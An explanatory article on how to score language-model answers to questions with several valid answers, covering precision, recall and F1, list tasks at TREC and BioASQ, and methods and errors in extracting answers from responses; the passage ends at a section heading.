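# Scoring language models on questions with several valid answers

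## Questions with several valid answers and how a response is scored

Many factual questions have more than one correct answer, such as which teams a footballer has played for or which countries a river crosses. Researchers use such questions to test the knowledge of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They must decide how to score a response that gives only some of the right answers, or all of them plus a wrong one.

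A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with answers to check against) usually asks for one fact at a time, such as the capital of Bhutan, so a response is simply right or wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) point out in *ListQA* that many real requests have several correct answers. A researcher may ask which countries ratified a treaty before a given year, or a clinician may ask which drugs a regulator approved for a condition in a certain period. These users need the complete set with nothing invented. A response can leave out correct answers or include wrong ones, and a single right-or-wrong mark doesn't show which happened.

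The question "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?" has four valid answers in the dataset YAGO-QA: the Argentina national team, FC Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) introduces the dataset, which is built from YAGO, a curated database of facts. Of the 19,137 questions in YAGO-QA, 6,239 have several answers.

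Those four teams form the reference set, the list of answers that the evaluator counts as correct. Each team is an atomic answer, an item that an evaluator can judge right or wrong by itself. How to divide text into atomic answers is partly a matter of choice. A person looking for Canada's official language in a text might underline "English and French" as one answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, recommend marking two, because a single phrase makes it unclear how many answers the question has. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gave a test for a similar unit, counting a piece of information as atomic if an assessor can decide, yes or no, whether it appears in a response.

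### Scoring one response by hand

Suppose a model responds to the Messi question like this:

> Messi spent most of his career at Barcelona. He left Barça for PSG in 2021 and joined Inter Miami in 2023. Although he moved to Spain as a boy, he never played for Spain.

An evaluator extracts the individual answers from a response, merges those that mean the same thing, matches the resulting answers to the reference set, and computes a score from the matches.

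| Words in the response | Offered as an answer? | After merging | In the reference set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | yes | FC Barcelona | yes |
| Barça | yes | FC Barcelona (again) | already matched |
| PSG | yes | Paris Saint-Germain | yes |
| Inter Miami | yes | Inter Miami | yes |
| Spain | no, the response denies it | – | – |

Three distinct answers survive, all of them correct. Argentina, the fourth team, is missing. Precision is the share of the response's distinct answers that are in the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the response contains. El Hamdani and colleagues write G for the set of answers that the model generated and T for the reference set; with vertical bars for "the number of items in", and G ∩ T for the items that the two sets have in common, the formulas are:

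precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the response above, precision is 3/3 = 1 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is then 1.5/1.75, or 0.857.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average is. A response that named only Barcelona would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.625, which is high for naming one team out of four, while F1 is 0.4. Wrong additions also lower the score. El Hamdani and colleagues illustrate their method with a response that lists Messi's three clubs and then the Spanish national team instead of the Argentine one. It gets the same three teams right as the prose response, but precision drops to 3/4 and F1 to 0.75.

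### Why exact match fails

The simplest way to score a response is exact match, which gives a point only if the response is identical to the reference text. This works reasonably well for one short answer but fails on lists. The prose response about Messi would get zero, and so would a list of all four teams in a different order. As El Hamdani and colleagues note, writing "PSG" for "Paris Saint-Germain", or getting three teams right out of four, makes the entire response wrong. They cite an earlier study of legal questions, by some of the same researchers, in which Mistral-7B's F1 was 7.8% with exact match and 60.1% with a looser matcher that accepted valid variants.

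Looser comparison of the whole text also has problems. For a YAGO-QA question about who owns a station on the Paris Métro, the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", the city's transport company. El Hamdani and colleagues report that the wrong answer "Paris" is closer to this reference by string similarity than the correct answer "RATP Group". Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observe that ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap between two texts, cannot separate the correct items in a list from the fabricated ones when it is run over an entire response.

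The whole list can instead be given to a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. A judge can recognize "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" as the same team. But Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that a judge given the full list tends to accept all of it when most items look plausible, and so overlooks individual items that were invented or left out. They therefore pair each item with a reference item first and have the judge assess one pair at a time.

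### Questions that need another rule

Precision and recall suit list questions, which ask for every member of a set. Many other questions have several valid answers but don't ask for all of them, and precision and recall can give absurd results on these.

The question "Name a team that Messi has played for" has four valid answers, and any one of them is enough. The response "Barcelona" is therefore fully correct, but its F1 against the four-team set is 0.4. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses a grading rule that fits this case better. A response is correct if every distinct item in it belongs to the set, even if it gives only one item, and incorrect if any item falls outside. The choice between the rules can reverse a ranking. A response that names all four teams and adds Spain has a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/4 and an F1 of 0.889, but it fails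 under the second rule, while "Barcelona" passes. Before scoring, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether the question calls for one valid answer or all of them, which isn't always clear from the wording.

Other questions have several answers because they can be read in several ways. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) studies these using 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November, so the right date depends on whether the question means the premiere or the cinema release. Another user asked how many career sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) Clay Matthews had. Two American football players have that name, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer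 and found at least two for more than half of the questions in the development and test portions. *ASQA* (2022), a follow-up that asks for paragraph-long answers, reports 2 to 46 readings for each ambiguous question.

A bare list of dates would leave the person who asked about Harry Potter none the wiser. The full AmbigQA task therefore asks the model for pairs, each made up of an answer and a version of the question that only this answer fits ("When did the film come out in cinemas?"). A pair earns no credit if its answer is not in the reference set. Otherwise its credit is a number f between 0 and 1, which measures how similar the model's version of the question is to the reference version. With m pairs from the model and n in the reference set:

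precision = (sum of credits) / m

recall = (sum of credits) / n

F1 follows as before. A model that gives both dates but attaches them to the wrong events loses credit here. Setting f to 1 throughout ignores the rewritten questions and gives the ordinary score on answers alone, which Min and colleagues also report. They also used that score to compare their annotators with each other, and the results show how hard it is to complete such sets. Annotators who worked separately on the same question reached an F1 of only 60.8% against one another. Agreement rose to 89.0% when co-authors compared their own work with 50 sets from the later checking stage.

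In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a test for telling ambiguous questions from list questions, which also have several answers. Under their test, a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi if Georgia means the country and Atlanta if it means the American state. A question about Messi's teams is a list question because all four answers are true together.

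The same test also identifies questions whose answers differ only in level of detail, which are neither list questions nor ambiguous ones. For example, "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in the AmbigQA data that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that fail their test. One asked where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its reference answers were a peak, a state and a country. An evaluator who computed recall over such a set of answers would penalize the response "Rome" for omitting Europe, even though "Rome" gives the asker all the information they wanted.

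Other sets of valid answers have no agreed boundary. "How should I organize my desk?", another example from Lee and colleagues, has many compatible answers and no complete list of them. An evaluator can still judge whether each suggestion is sensible, which gives a sort of precision, but can't calculate recall without a total number of valid answers to divide by. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran exclude questions such as "top 10 vegan restaurants in NYC" from their benchmark for a similar reason. Fixing the answer would require choosing a particular website, and the test would then measure whether a model had learned that website.

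The set of valid answers can also change over time. A café chain's branches change from year to year, so the ListQA annotators asked which branches had opened from 2000 to 2024. The Messi question has no date range, so its reference set will need a fifth team if he signs for another club.

### One answer under several names

These cases all differ from a single answer that has several names. "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" are two surface forms, or ways of writing the name, of one club. Min and colleagues store each reference answer as an alias list, a set of acceptable strings such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". The reference set is then a set of alias lists, and recall counts each list as one answer. If an evaluator entered PSG and Paris Saint-Germain as separate reference answers, the Messi set would grow to five, and a response that named every team once could score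 at most 4/5 on recall.

An automatic score can be high for a reworded reference answer but low for a different answer that is also correct. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) sorts responses into eight classes, with separate classes for equivalent wordings of the reference answer, alternative correct answers, partial answers, and answers that add valid or invalid extras. Human annotators applied the classes to responses from three older models on 1,000 questions, and all eight occurred. CAP, an automatic correctness score that runs up to 100, averaged 78.8 for GPT-4o's equivalent wordings, 31.6 for its alternative correct answers and 25.7 for its plainly invalid ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternative correct answers averaged 26.8, which was lower than the 38.8 for invalid ones.

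### List questions at TREC and BioASQ

Evaluators met most of these problems long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, and in 2001 it added a list task to the track on question answering. One question, which NIST's *List Task* (2002) gives as an example, was "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" A system could return at most nine titles, and an assessor judged them as a set. The score, in the terms of NIST's *QA List Evaluation*, was:

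accuracy = number of distinct correct instances / target number of instances

An instance here is an atomic answer, as defined above. Wrong guesses did not lower the score under this formula. A system that could name six of the novels could fill the three remaining places with guesses, and only the cap of nine answers limited how many it could add.

The question also indicated how many answers to look for, but people searching for something seldom know that number. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiSpanQA, a dataset of Google queries, and found that for 75.9% of the questions they checked, readers would need the source text to know the number of answers. One of their examples is which countries the Danube flows through (there are ten).

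By 2003 the track had moved to precision and recall, and the 2004 questions included some as open as what books Franz Kafka wrote. Voorhees describes a list question as shorthand for asking the same single-answer question many times. Precision was D/N and recall was D/S, where D is the number of correct, distinct responses, N is the number of responses the system returned, including repeats, and S is the number of known correct answers. If S = 4, a system that returned Barcelona, Barça, PSG and Inter Miami would have D = 3 and N = 4, so its F1 would be 0.75, compared with 0.857 without the repeated answer.

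The assessors compiled the set of known answers from their own searches and all the correct responses from participating systems, so its completeness depended partly on who took part. The 55 questions had an average of 8.8 known answers each, with a range of 2 to 41. The best system averaged an F1 of 0.622, the next 0.486 and the third 0.258. Human judgment added little noise to these scores. The assessors separately judged fifteen pairs of entries with identical lists, and the average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.006.

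BioASQ, a series of challenges in biomedical question answering that began in 2012, adopted the list question but changed how repeats are scored. Experts write a reference list for each question, with synonyms for every entry, and later add synonyms they missed after reading the systems' lists. Under BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications*, an entity that appears several times in a response counts once, whatever names it goes by, so the second mention of Barcelona would not lower the score. The official measure is the average F1 over the questions. The most common symptoms of a disease, one of the examples in the specifications, have no sharp cutoff, so the experts' list determines which symptoms count as correct.

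The list questions are still in use and remain much harder than the yes-or-no questions in the same challenge. *BioASQ at CLEF2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the thirteenth edition the top F1 on list questions was 0.57, while the best systems reached 0.97 on yes-or-no questions. Giving the systems relevant passages that experts had selected did not raise the top list score.

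## Separating a response into atomic answers

The systems at TREC and BioASQ returned lists, so the assessors already had separate items to judge. A chatbot usually answers in sentences, and an evaluator has to turn these into a list of atomic answers before scoring, a step called extraction. The response gets no credit for a correct name that the evaluator misses, and its precision can drop if the evaluator extracts a name that the response didn't offer as an answer.

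There are four ways to get separate answers, with different requirements and costs:

| Approach | Input | Output | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a format and parse it | a response that follows the format | a list of items | no extra model call |
| Search for each reference answer | any response, plus the reference set | yes or no for each reference answer | no extra model call |
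| Extract with a language model | any response, plus the question | a list of items | at least one extra model call |
| Constrain generation | a list of permitted names and control over how the model generates text | a list of permitted names | a special run of the tested model |

### Prescribing a format and parsing it

An evaluator can tell the model how to lay out its answer and then split the response by rule. ListQA's prompt shows the model two layouts. One is a plain numbered list, and the other, for questions that also ask for details, puts each detail on its own line under the item, as in "* Result: Won". The model has to choose the layout that fits the question, give 3 to 10 items and add nothing the question did not ask for.

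Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran split the response with two regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The first finds the numbered items:

```
\n\d+\.\s(.+?)(?=\n\d+\.|\Z)
```

This matches a line break, a number, a full stop and a space. It then captures the text that follows, up to the next numbered line or the end of the response. An item can run over several lines, so the captured text includes any details listed under it. The second pattern works inside each item:

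```
^\* (.*?): (.*?)$
```

The parser finds lines that begin with an asterisk and splits each at the colon into a label and a value. One ListQA question asks for the years in which works by Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award and the titles of those works. If a response has "1. 2018" and, on the next line, "* Work: IDGAF", the parser returns the main element "2018" with the detail "Work: IDGAF".

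Parsing takes almost no compute and always gives the same output for the same text, but the patterns match only exact formatting. The first pattern starts with a line break, so it misses the first item in any response that opens directly with "1." unless the program adds a line break in front. The second doesn't match details marked with hyphens instead of asterisks.

A prescribed format also makes the score depend on formatting as well as knowledge. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe a response about undefeated college basketball teams that listed the year and record under each of three teams, but explained how their seasons ended in a sentence after the list. Their method marks all three endings as incorrect because they are in the wrong place. Some responses contain no list for the parser to read. This almost never happened with GPT-5.4 mini, but it did in 2.0% of responses from Gemma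 4 31B, an open model from Google, and in 9.5% when that model reasoned before answering. More often, models chose the wrong layout, such as adding details to a plain list, which still leaves the main items readable.

A looser splitting rule accepts more layouts. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asks models for complete sets with a median of 12 members, such as the parts of the digestive tract. Its program splits the response at every line break, comma and semicolon, including Chinese commas and semicolons. It then strips list markers such as "1)" and "•", trims spaces and removes duplicates.

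Splitting at commas works on "FC Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain, Inter Miami". If "and" replaces the last comma, the program returns only two items, "FC Barcelona" and "Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami". It would also split "University of California, Berkeley" in two. The prose response about Messi in the previous section contains a single comma, so splitting it gives two long fragments, neither of which is a team name.

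Some evaluators use rules first and a language model only where the rules fail. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect multimodal models, does this for multiple-choice questions. A regular expression searches for the letter of the chosen option. If it finds none, GPT-4o mini reads the response, and if that fails too, the response counts as incorrect. This saves most of the model calls. It is less suited to lists, because a parser that finds only three of four items still returns a normal-looking list, so the evaluator doesn't call the language model to find the fourth.

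*REST* (2025) put several problems in each prompt and compared rules with a model for extracting the answers from the response. Extraction with Gemma 3 27B gave modestly higher scores than rules, but the study kept rules as its default. This finding may not carry over to list answers, because the names in them vary more than the short final answers in standard notation that *REST* extracted.

### Searching the response for each reference answer

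An evaluator can also skip parsing the response and search all of it for each reference answer, as ListQA's Relaxed-Recall does. Relaxed-Recall converts the response and the reference answers to lower case, tidies the spacing in the reference answers, and checks whether each one occurs anywhere in the response. The score is the share of reference answers found. If the question asks for details, each detail is searched for and counted separately.

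Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use this measure to separate a model's factual knowledge from its ability to follow the layout. One question asks which films won a South African award for best feature between 2017 and 2022. The reference set is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A response that names three of these and adds *Wonderlus* gets a Relaxed-Recall of 3/4, whether it is a numbered list or a paragraph.

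The search finds only the exact wording. In the Messi response, it would find "Inter Miami" but not "FC Barcelona" or "Paris Saint-Germain", because the response contains "Barcelona", "Barça" and "PSG". Recall would be 1/4 instead of 3/4. Searching for every name on each answer's alias list would fix this. But short names turn up inside longer ones, so a plain search finds Niger in "Nigeria" and Oman in "Romania". The search also ignores context. If Spain were in the reference set, the response would get credit for it from the sentence saying that Messi never played for Spain.

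Even a perfect search of this kind can't measure precision, because it counts only the answers that are in the reference set, not all the distinct answers in the response. A response that named Messi's four teams and a response that named every football team in the world, national teams included, would both have a recall of 1.

ListQA's Relaxed-Precision checks each parsed item against the reference text, which makes it sensitive to layout. On questions that called for a plain list, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite nearly always used the wrong layout, with a format score of 3.8%. Its recall was 44.1%, but its precision was only 28.5%. Unrequested details probably account for much of the low precision, because the measure checks every detail under an item separately. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a format score of 98.5%, a recall of 59.9% and a precision of 66.5%.

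### Extracting the list with a language model

A language model can read a response in ordinary prose and work out which names in it are meant as answers. Early work on this dealt with questions that have a single answer. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on one set of school maths problems using the extraction rules of three popular evaluation programs, with all other settings equal. The model's scores were 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%.

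They then trained 19 small models to extract answers, using 26,900 responses labeled with the answer to extract. On kinds of task not in the training data, the smallest model, with 500 million parameters, extracted the right answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best of the three rule-based programs and 69.6% for GPT-4 with a prompt. Extracting answers from 800 responses cost $5.06 with GPT-4 and about $0.02 with the smallest model.

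The best rule-based program correctly judged whether a response was right or wrong in 88.7% of cases, though it extracted the right answer in only 74.4%. If it extracts nothing from a wrong response, it still marks the response wrong. With lists, missed items usually do change the score, because missing a wrong item usually raises precision and missing a right one lowers recall.

xFinder's models can't simply be reused for list questions. They look for one final answer, and their instructions treat several different answers as either a correction or a failure to decide. *REST* and *Promptception* later used general-purpose models with a prompt instead of training a special extractor, and this approach is easier to adapt to lists. A prompt for list questions could look like this:

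> Below are a question and a response. List every answer to the question that the response offers.
>
> 1. Use only the response. Do not answer the question yourself or add anything from your own knowledge.
> 2. Make a separate entry for each answer, so "Barcelona and PSG" becomes two entries.
> 3. For each entry, give the answer in the response's own wording and copy the exact passage that contains it.
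> 4. Leave out names that the response rejects, corrects or mentions only as background.
> 5. If the response is unsure about an answer, include it and mark it "unsure".
> 6. If two entries may refer to the same thing, keep both.
> 7. If the response offers no answer, return an empty list.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Response: {response}

For the Messi response, the output should be Barcelona, Barça, PSG and Inter Miami, each with the passage it came from. Spain is left out because the response rejects it.

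The extractor needs the question because the same text can answer different questions. If the question were "In which years did Messi change clubs?", the answers would be 2021 and 2023. But the extractor may answer the question itself and add Argentina, which is not in the response. The prompts in *REST* and *xFinder* both guard against this, in *REST* with the instruction "Don't try to answer the original question."

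The prompt above does not include the reference set. An extractor given the correct answers may find those more reliably than the wrong ones, which are also needed to compute precision. xFinder's prompt includes a range of possible answers, but for a multiple-choice question this range also contains the wrong options. An open question, such as the one about Messi, usually has no such list.

Copying the passage lets a program search the response for it and reject any entry whose passage isn't there. The answer itself needs a separate field because prose often shortens names. For example, "the Argentine and Spanish national teams" doesn't contain "Argentine national team". Keeping the response's own wording also means that a later step decides whether Barcelona and Barça are the same club, and the evaluator can inspect that decision. xFinder's models, by contrast, extract and match in one step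 by returning the permitted option that best fits the response.

An evaluator needs a policy for uncertain answers. Under xFinder's rules, a later correction replaces an earlier answer, and a response that wavers without settling counts as having no valid answer. For a list, the extractor has to decide item by item. Suppose a response adds that Messi "may also have played for Newell's Old Boys", the club whose youth team he played for. An evaluator can count such names or ignore them, but must treat right and wrong ones alike. Crediting uncertain names that are right while ignoring those that are wrong would reward over-listing, which means adding doubtful answers to raise recall. Withholding the reference set from the extractor prevents this unequal treatment. If the extractor also marks the uncertain names, the evaluator can compute the score both with and without them.

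Evaluators disagree about responses that contain no answer. *Promptception* counts them as incorrect, while Yu and colleagues argue that an irrelevant response should not count as an error, because the test is meant to measure knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to follow instructions. Recording an empty list for these responses lets an evaluator apply either rule and report how often a model gave no answer. It also shows that the extractor ran and found nothing, rather than failing with an error.

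### Extracting and judging in one prompt

The extraction prompt above leaves matching for later. Many evaluators save calls by having one prompt do both. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, test AI agents that search the web on 900 tasks, many of which ask for a complete list. They describe a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that compares each extracted answer with the reference set. But the prompt they publish has no separate extraction step. The judge receives the question, the reference set and the full response, and returns three things:

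- a short explanation
- true or false for each reference answer, depending on whether the response contains it
- a list of "excessive answers", which are in the response but not in the reference set

In the example in the prompt, the reference answers are Belgium and France, and the response names both and adds Italy. The judge should mark the two reference answers as true and list Italy as excessive. If h is the number of reference answers marked true, e the number of excessive answers and n the size of the reference set, the score follows from:

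precision = h / (h + e)

recall = h / n

Here precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.8. Like Relaxed-Recall, this method searches for each reference answer, but it uses a language model instead of matching exact wording. It also lists the extra answers, so precision can be calculated. Synonyms such as Barcelona and Barça count once because they support the same reference answer.

*MoNaCo* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require information from dozens of documents, also uses one prompt, but asks for a count. The judge lists the answers that appear in both the response and the reference set, and gives the total number of unique answers in the response. Precision is the number of listed answers divided by that total. An evaluator can check the listed answers one by one, but a wrong total is hard to trace because the judge doesn't list every answer it counted. DeepSearchQA's list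 of extra answers is easier to check.

A combined prompt needs one call per response, while separate extraction needs one call for the list and more for any matches that can't be resolved with simple rules. But separate extraction gives the evaluator a list made without knowledge of the correct answers and shows whether an error came from extraction or from matching. If someone later corrects the reference set, the evaluator can rescore the old lists without going back to the responses.

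The combined prompt also leaves some decisions to the judge. DeepSearchQA's instructions don't cover names that a response rejects and don't require each wrong answer to be listed only once. If the judge listed Spain as an excessive answer in the Messi response, precision would fall from 1 to 3/4 and F1 from 0.857 to 0.75.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judging a whole list at once agreed poorly with human ratings. DeepSearchQA's prompt partly avoids this by requiring a verdict on every reference answer. The prompt doesn't require one for the other names in the response, so the judge is more likely to overlook a wrong answer than a missing one.

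### Constraining what the model can write

The remaining approach changes how the tested model generates its response, so that no extraction is necessary. In Retrieval-Constrained Decoding, El Hamdani and colleagues allow the model to write only names from a fixed list. It works as follows:

1. **Choose one name for each entity.** They use the title of its Wikipedia article, so the club is always "Paris Saint-Germain FC" and never "PSG".
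2. **Collect the candidates.** Each question comes from a relation in a database, such as "capital" or "manufacturer". The candidates are all the entities that the database lists as an answer for that relation, for any subject. A question about the capital of one country therefore has every capital in the database as a candidate.
3. **Build a prefix tree.** A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. The tree stores the candidate names token by token, and names that begin the same way share a branch. "Paris Saint-Germain FC" and "Paris FC" share "Paris" and then divide.
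4. **Generate along the tree.** At each step, the model can choose only tokens that continue a candidate name. After "Paris", it can go on to "Saint" or "FC" but not to "Hilton".
5. **Separate the answers.** When a name is complete, the model can either stop or write a special separator token and start another name.

If the model always takes its most probable option, the choice in step 4 is:

next token = the t in V(s) with the highest p(t | question, text so far)

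Here, s is the part of the name written so far, V(s) is the set of tokens that continue at least one candidate, and p is the model's ordinary probability for a token. The model itself doesn't change. A program splits the output at the separators and compares the names with the reference set by exact match. This is safe because the output and the reference set use the same names.

The gains were large. The table gives F1, in percent, for ordinary generation and for two versions of the constraint. In the middle column, the candidates for every question were the same 3,643,601 entities, which were all the entities with a Wikipedia page that are an answer for at least one relation in YAGO-QA.

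| Model and dataset | No constraint | Same 3.6 million names for every question | Names for the question's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, YAGO-QA | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, YAGO-QA | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, KAMEL | 8.7 | not tested | 32.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that models know much more than ordinary scoring shows, because exact match rejects correct answers in the wrong form. Some of their results support this. KAMEL is an older dataset of 12,200 questions on more specialized subjects. On its questions about singers' voice types, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% without the constraint and 45.3% with it. A model of this size very likely knew some singers' voice types, so most of its correct answers were probably in a form that the scoring rejected.

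But the constraint also rules out wrong answers. The candidates always include the correct answers and exclude everything that is not an answer for that relation, which makes the task more like a multiple-choice question with a very long list of options. One published example asks for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*. The model answered Punjabi without the constraint and Hindi, the correct answer, with it. Punjabi and Hindi are different languages, so exact match had not rejected a correct answer here.

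The test with 3.6 million names helps to separate the two effects because it still forces the model to use standard names but rules out far fewer wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, F1 rose by only 3.5 points in this test, compared with 13.7 points for the full method, so about three quarters of the gain appeared only when the candidates were limited to the question's relation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the large set accounted for 8.3 points of the full method's 12.2-point gain, or about two thirds.

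This division is only approximate. The large set contains many similar names, and a model that knows the right club may end up at the wrong entry, so some of the gain from the narrower list may still come from naming. The constraint also doesn't supply the answers by itself. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, reached an F1 of only 2.5% on YAGO-QA with the full method, below the 5.1% from always giving the most common answer for the relation. The results show that models can often pick out the right answer from a list of candidates, which is a weaker ability than producing it unaided.

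The comparison also depends on a harsh baseline. When asked who manufactured the Delta rockets, the unconstrained model wrote a sentence naming McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed Martin and United Launch Alliance. Two of these are among the four reference answers, so scoring the sentence by hand gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.57. The constrained model gave only McDonnell Douglas, for an F1 of 0.4. In this case, careful extraction from free text would have found more correct answers than the constraint did. El Hamdani and colleagues don't report a baseline with a language-model extractor and alias lists, which would show how much of the overall gain comes from better scoring.

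The method needs control over each token, so it can't be used with models available only through an interface that returns finished text. For these models, an evaluator can put the candidate names in the prompt. When El Hamdani and colleagues tried this on relations with few enough candidates to fit, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 32.5%, almost the same as the 33.0% with constrained generation, with higher recall and lower precision. The F1 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a much smaller model, dropped from 14.6% to 4.3%.

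Constrained generation is also unsuitable for measuring how often a model generates made-up answers, because a model that would have invented a football club has to output a real one. Correct answers that are missing from the candidates can't be generated either.

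## Errors that the extraction step adds

An extractor, whether a set of rules or a language model, can misread a response, which changes the score even though the tested model's answers stay the same. The table shows how different mistakes affect the score of the Messi response from the first section, which names three clubs (Barcelona, PSG and Inter Miami), leaves out Argentina and says that Messi never played for Spain.

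| What the extractor does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the response correctly | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.857 |
| Misses Inter Miami | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.667 |
| Adds Newell's Old Boys, which the response never mentions | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Adds Argentina, which the response never mentions | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 |
| Includes Spain, which the response rejects | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Joins PSG and Inter Miami into one entry, which can match only one club | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.667 |
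| Splits Inter Miami into "Inter" and "Miami", neither of which matches | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| Looks for a numbered list and finds nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some extraction mistakes raise the score. For example, if a response is missing only Argentina and the extractor adds it, the response gets a perfect F1. The errors also may not cancel out when an evaluator compares models, because an extractor may work better on one model's writing style than on another's.

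### Missed answers

Long lists are the hardest to extract in full. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on extracting data from business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50 pages, and commercial models often stopped before the end of a long list. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first, so their ranking calls for some caution.

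The length of the output seems to matter more than the length of the source text. Another benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026) from Contextual AI, found that models did best on its longest documents, credit agreements, from which they had to extract only a few scattered facts. Research papers were harder because some had more than 100 citations to list. A chatbot's response that names 100 species also needs 100 entries, even though it is much shorter than a credit agreement.

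Suppose a response gives 20 answers, 15 of them correct, and the reference set also has 20. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the extractor stops after 12 answers, 9 of them correct, precision is still 0.75, but recall drops to 0.45 and F1 to 0.56.

Extractors can also miss the beginning of a response. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained a model that extracts claims from long responses and checks them against evidence. Its first author read 21 responses and found no invented claims, but about 29% of the responses had claims missing. In half of those cases, only about three responses, the model had taken claims only from the last few sentences. If this happened with a response that lists its answers first and comments on them afterwards, the extractor could miss the answers.

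Extraction rules written for single answers drop list items by design. The extraction policy in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) keeps the first valid name when a response lists several. That rule would extract only Barcelona from the Messi response, giving an F1 of 0.4.

### Invented answers

An extractor may invent entries because the prompt asks for too many. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested this by varying the number of items stated in the extraction request. They gave eight open models 558 documents, each with 0 to 6 items of a given kind, such as requests in an email or medications in a case report. One email contained a single request, about how the recipient expected to divide their time. When asked for at least three requests, Qwen3.5-9B returned the real one, a sentence saying the answer would only be a guess, and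 the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The table gives the share of lists that were longer than they should have been, on documents with fewer items than the stated number.

| Number stated in the request | Lists that were too long |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| "Up to" the number, in the instruction | 42.7% |
| At least the number, in the description of the output format | 55.4% |

Adding a line to the request saying that fewer items were fine removed the extra length on average, but the models then missed more real items. Some software automatically sends back lists that are too short with an error message, which raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0% with Qwen3.5-9B. Barali and Paudel didn't test closed models, which may behave differently.

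It is therefore safest to ask the extractor for a list without stating a number, even when the size of the reference lists is known. Every ListQA reference list has at least three items, but the response about Dua Lipa in ListQA's scoring example gives only two. If an evaluator set three as the extractor's minimum to match the reference lists, the extractor would have to add an item that the response did not give.

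Giving the extractor the exact size of the reference set is also a mistake, although it can make extraction look better. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) found that models extracted claims from documents much better when given the number of claims to expect. That number described the document itself, whereas in scoring the reference set's size describes the correct answer, which the response may not contain. An extractor told to find four teams in the Messi response would be more likely to add Argentina or Spain.

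### Answers supplied by the extractor or the reference set

A language model that extracts the answers from "Messi played for Barcelona, PSG and Inter Milan" may use facts learned in training to silently replace Inter Milan with the correct club, Inter Miami. Scored as written against four valid answers, the response has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.57. The replacement raises these scores to 3/3, 3/4 and 0.86.

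*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, used as the extractor, would "occasionally answer the question itself" when a response was unclear. The researchers therefore showed GPT-4o only the response, without the question. This works when the response contains one obvious final answer, but an extractor needs the question to pull out a list of answers.

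A visible reference set creates a similar risk, because the extractor can copy from it. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) uses a single prompt that gives a language model the question, the reference answer and the response. The prompt forbids the model to solve the question or complete an unfinished answer, and it requires an exact quotation of at most 20 words for every answer marked correct. The quotation makes undeserved credit easier to find, but the prompt doesn't require one for answers marked wrong, so a correct answer that the model misread would be harder to find.

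If the extraction step copies answers from the reference set that the response did not give, it adds only correct answers, so precision and recall can both rise. Weak responses gain the most because they are missing the most answers, and this shrinks the differences between models.

### Names that the response doesn't offer as answers

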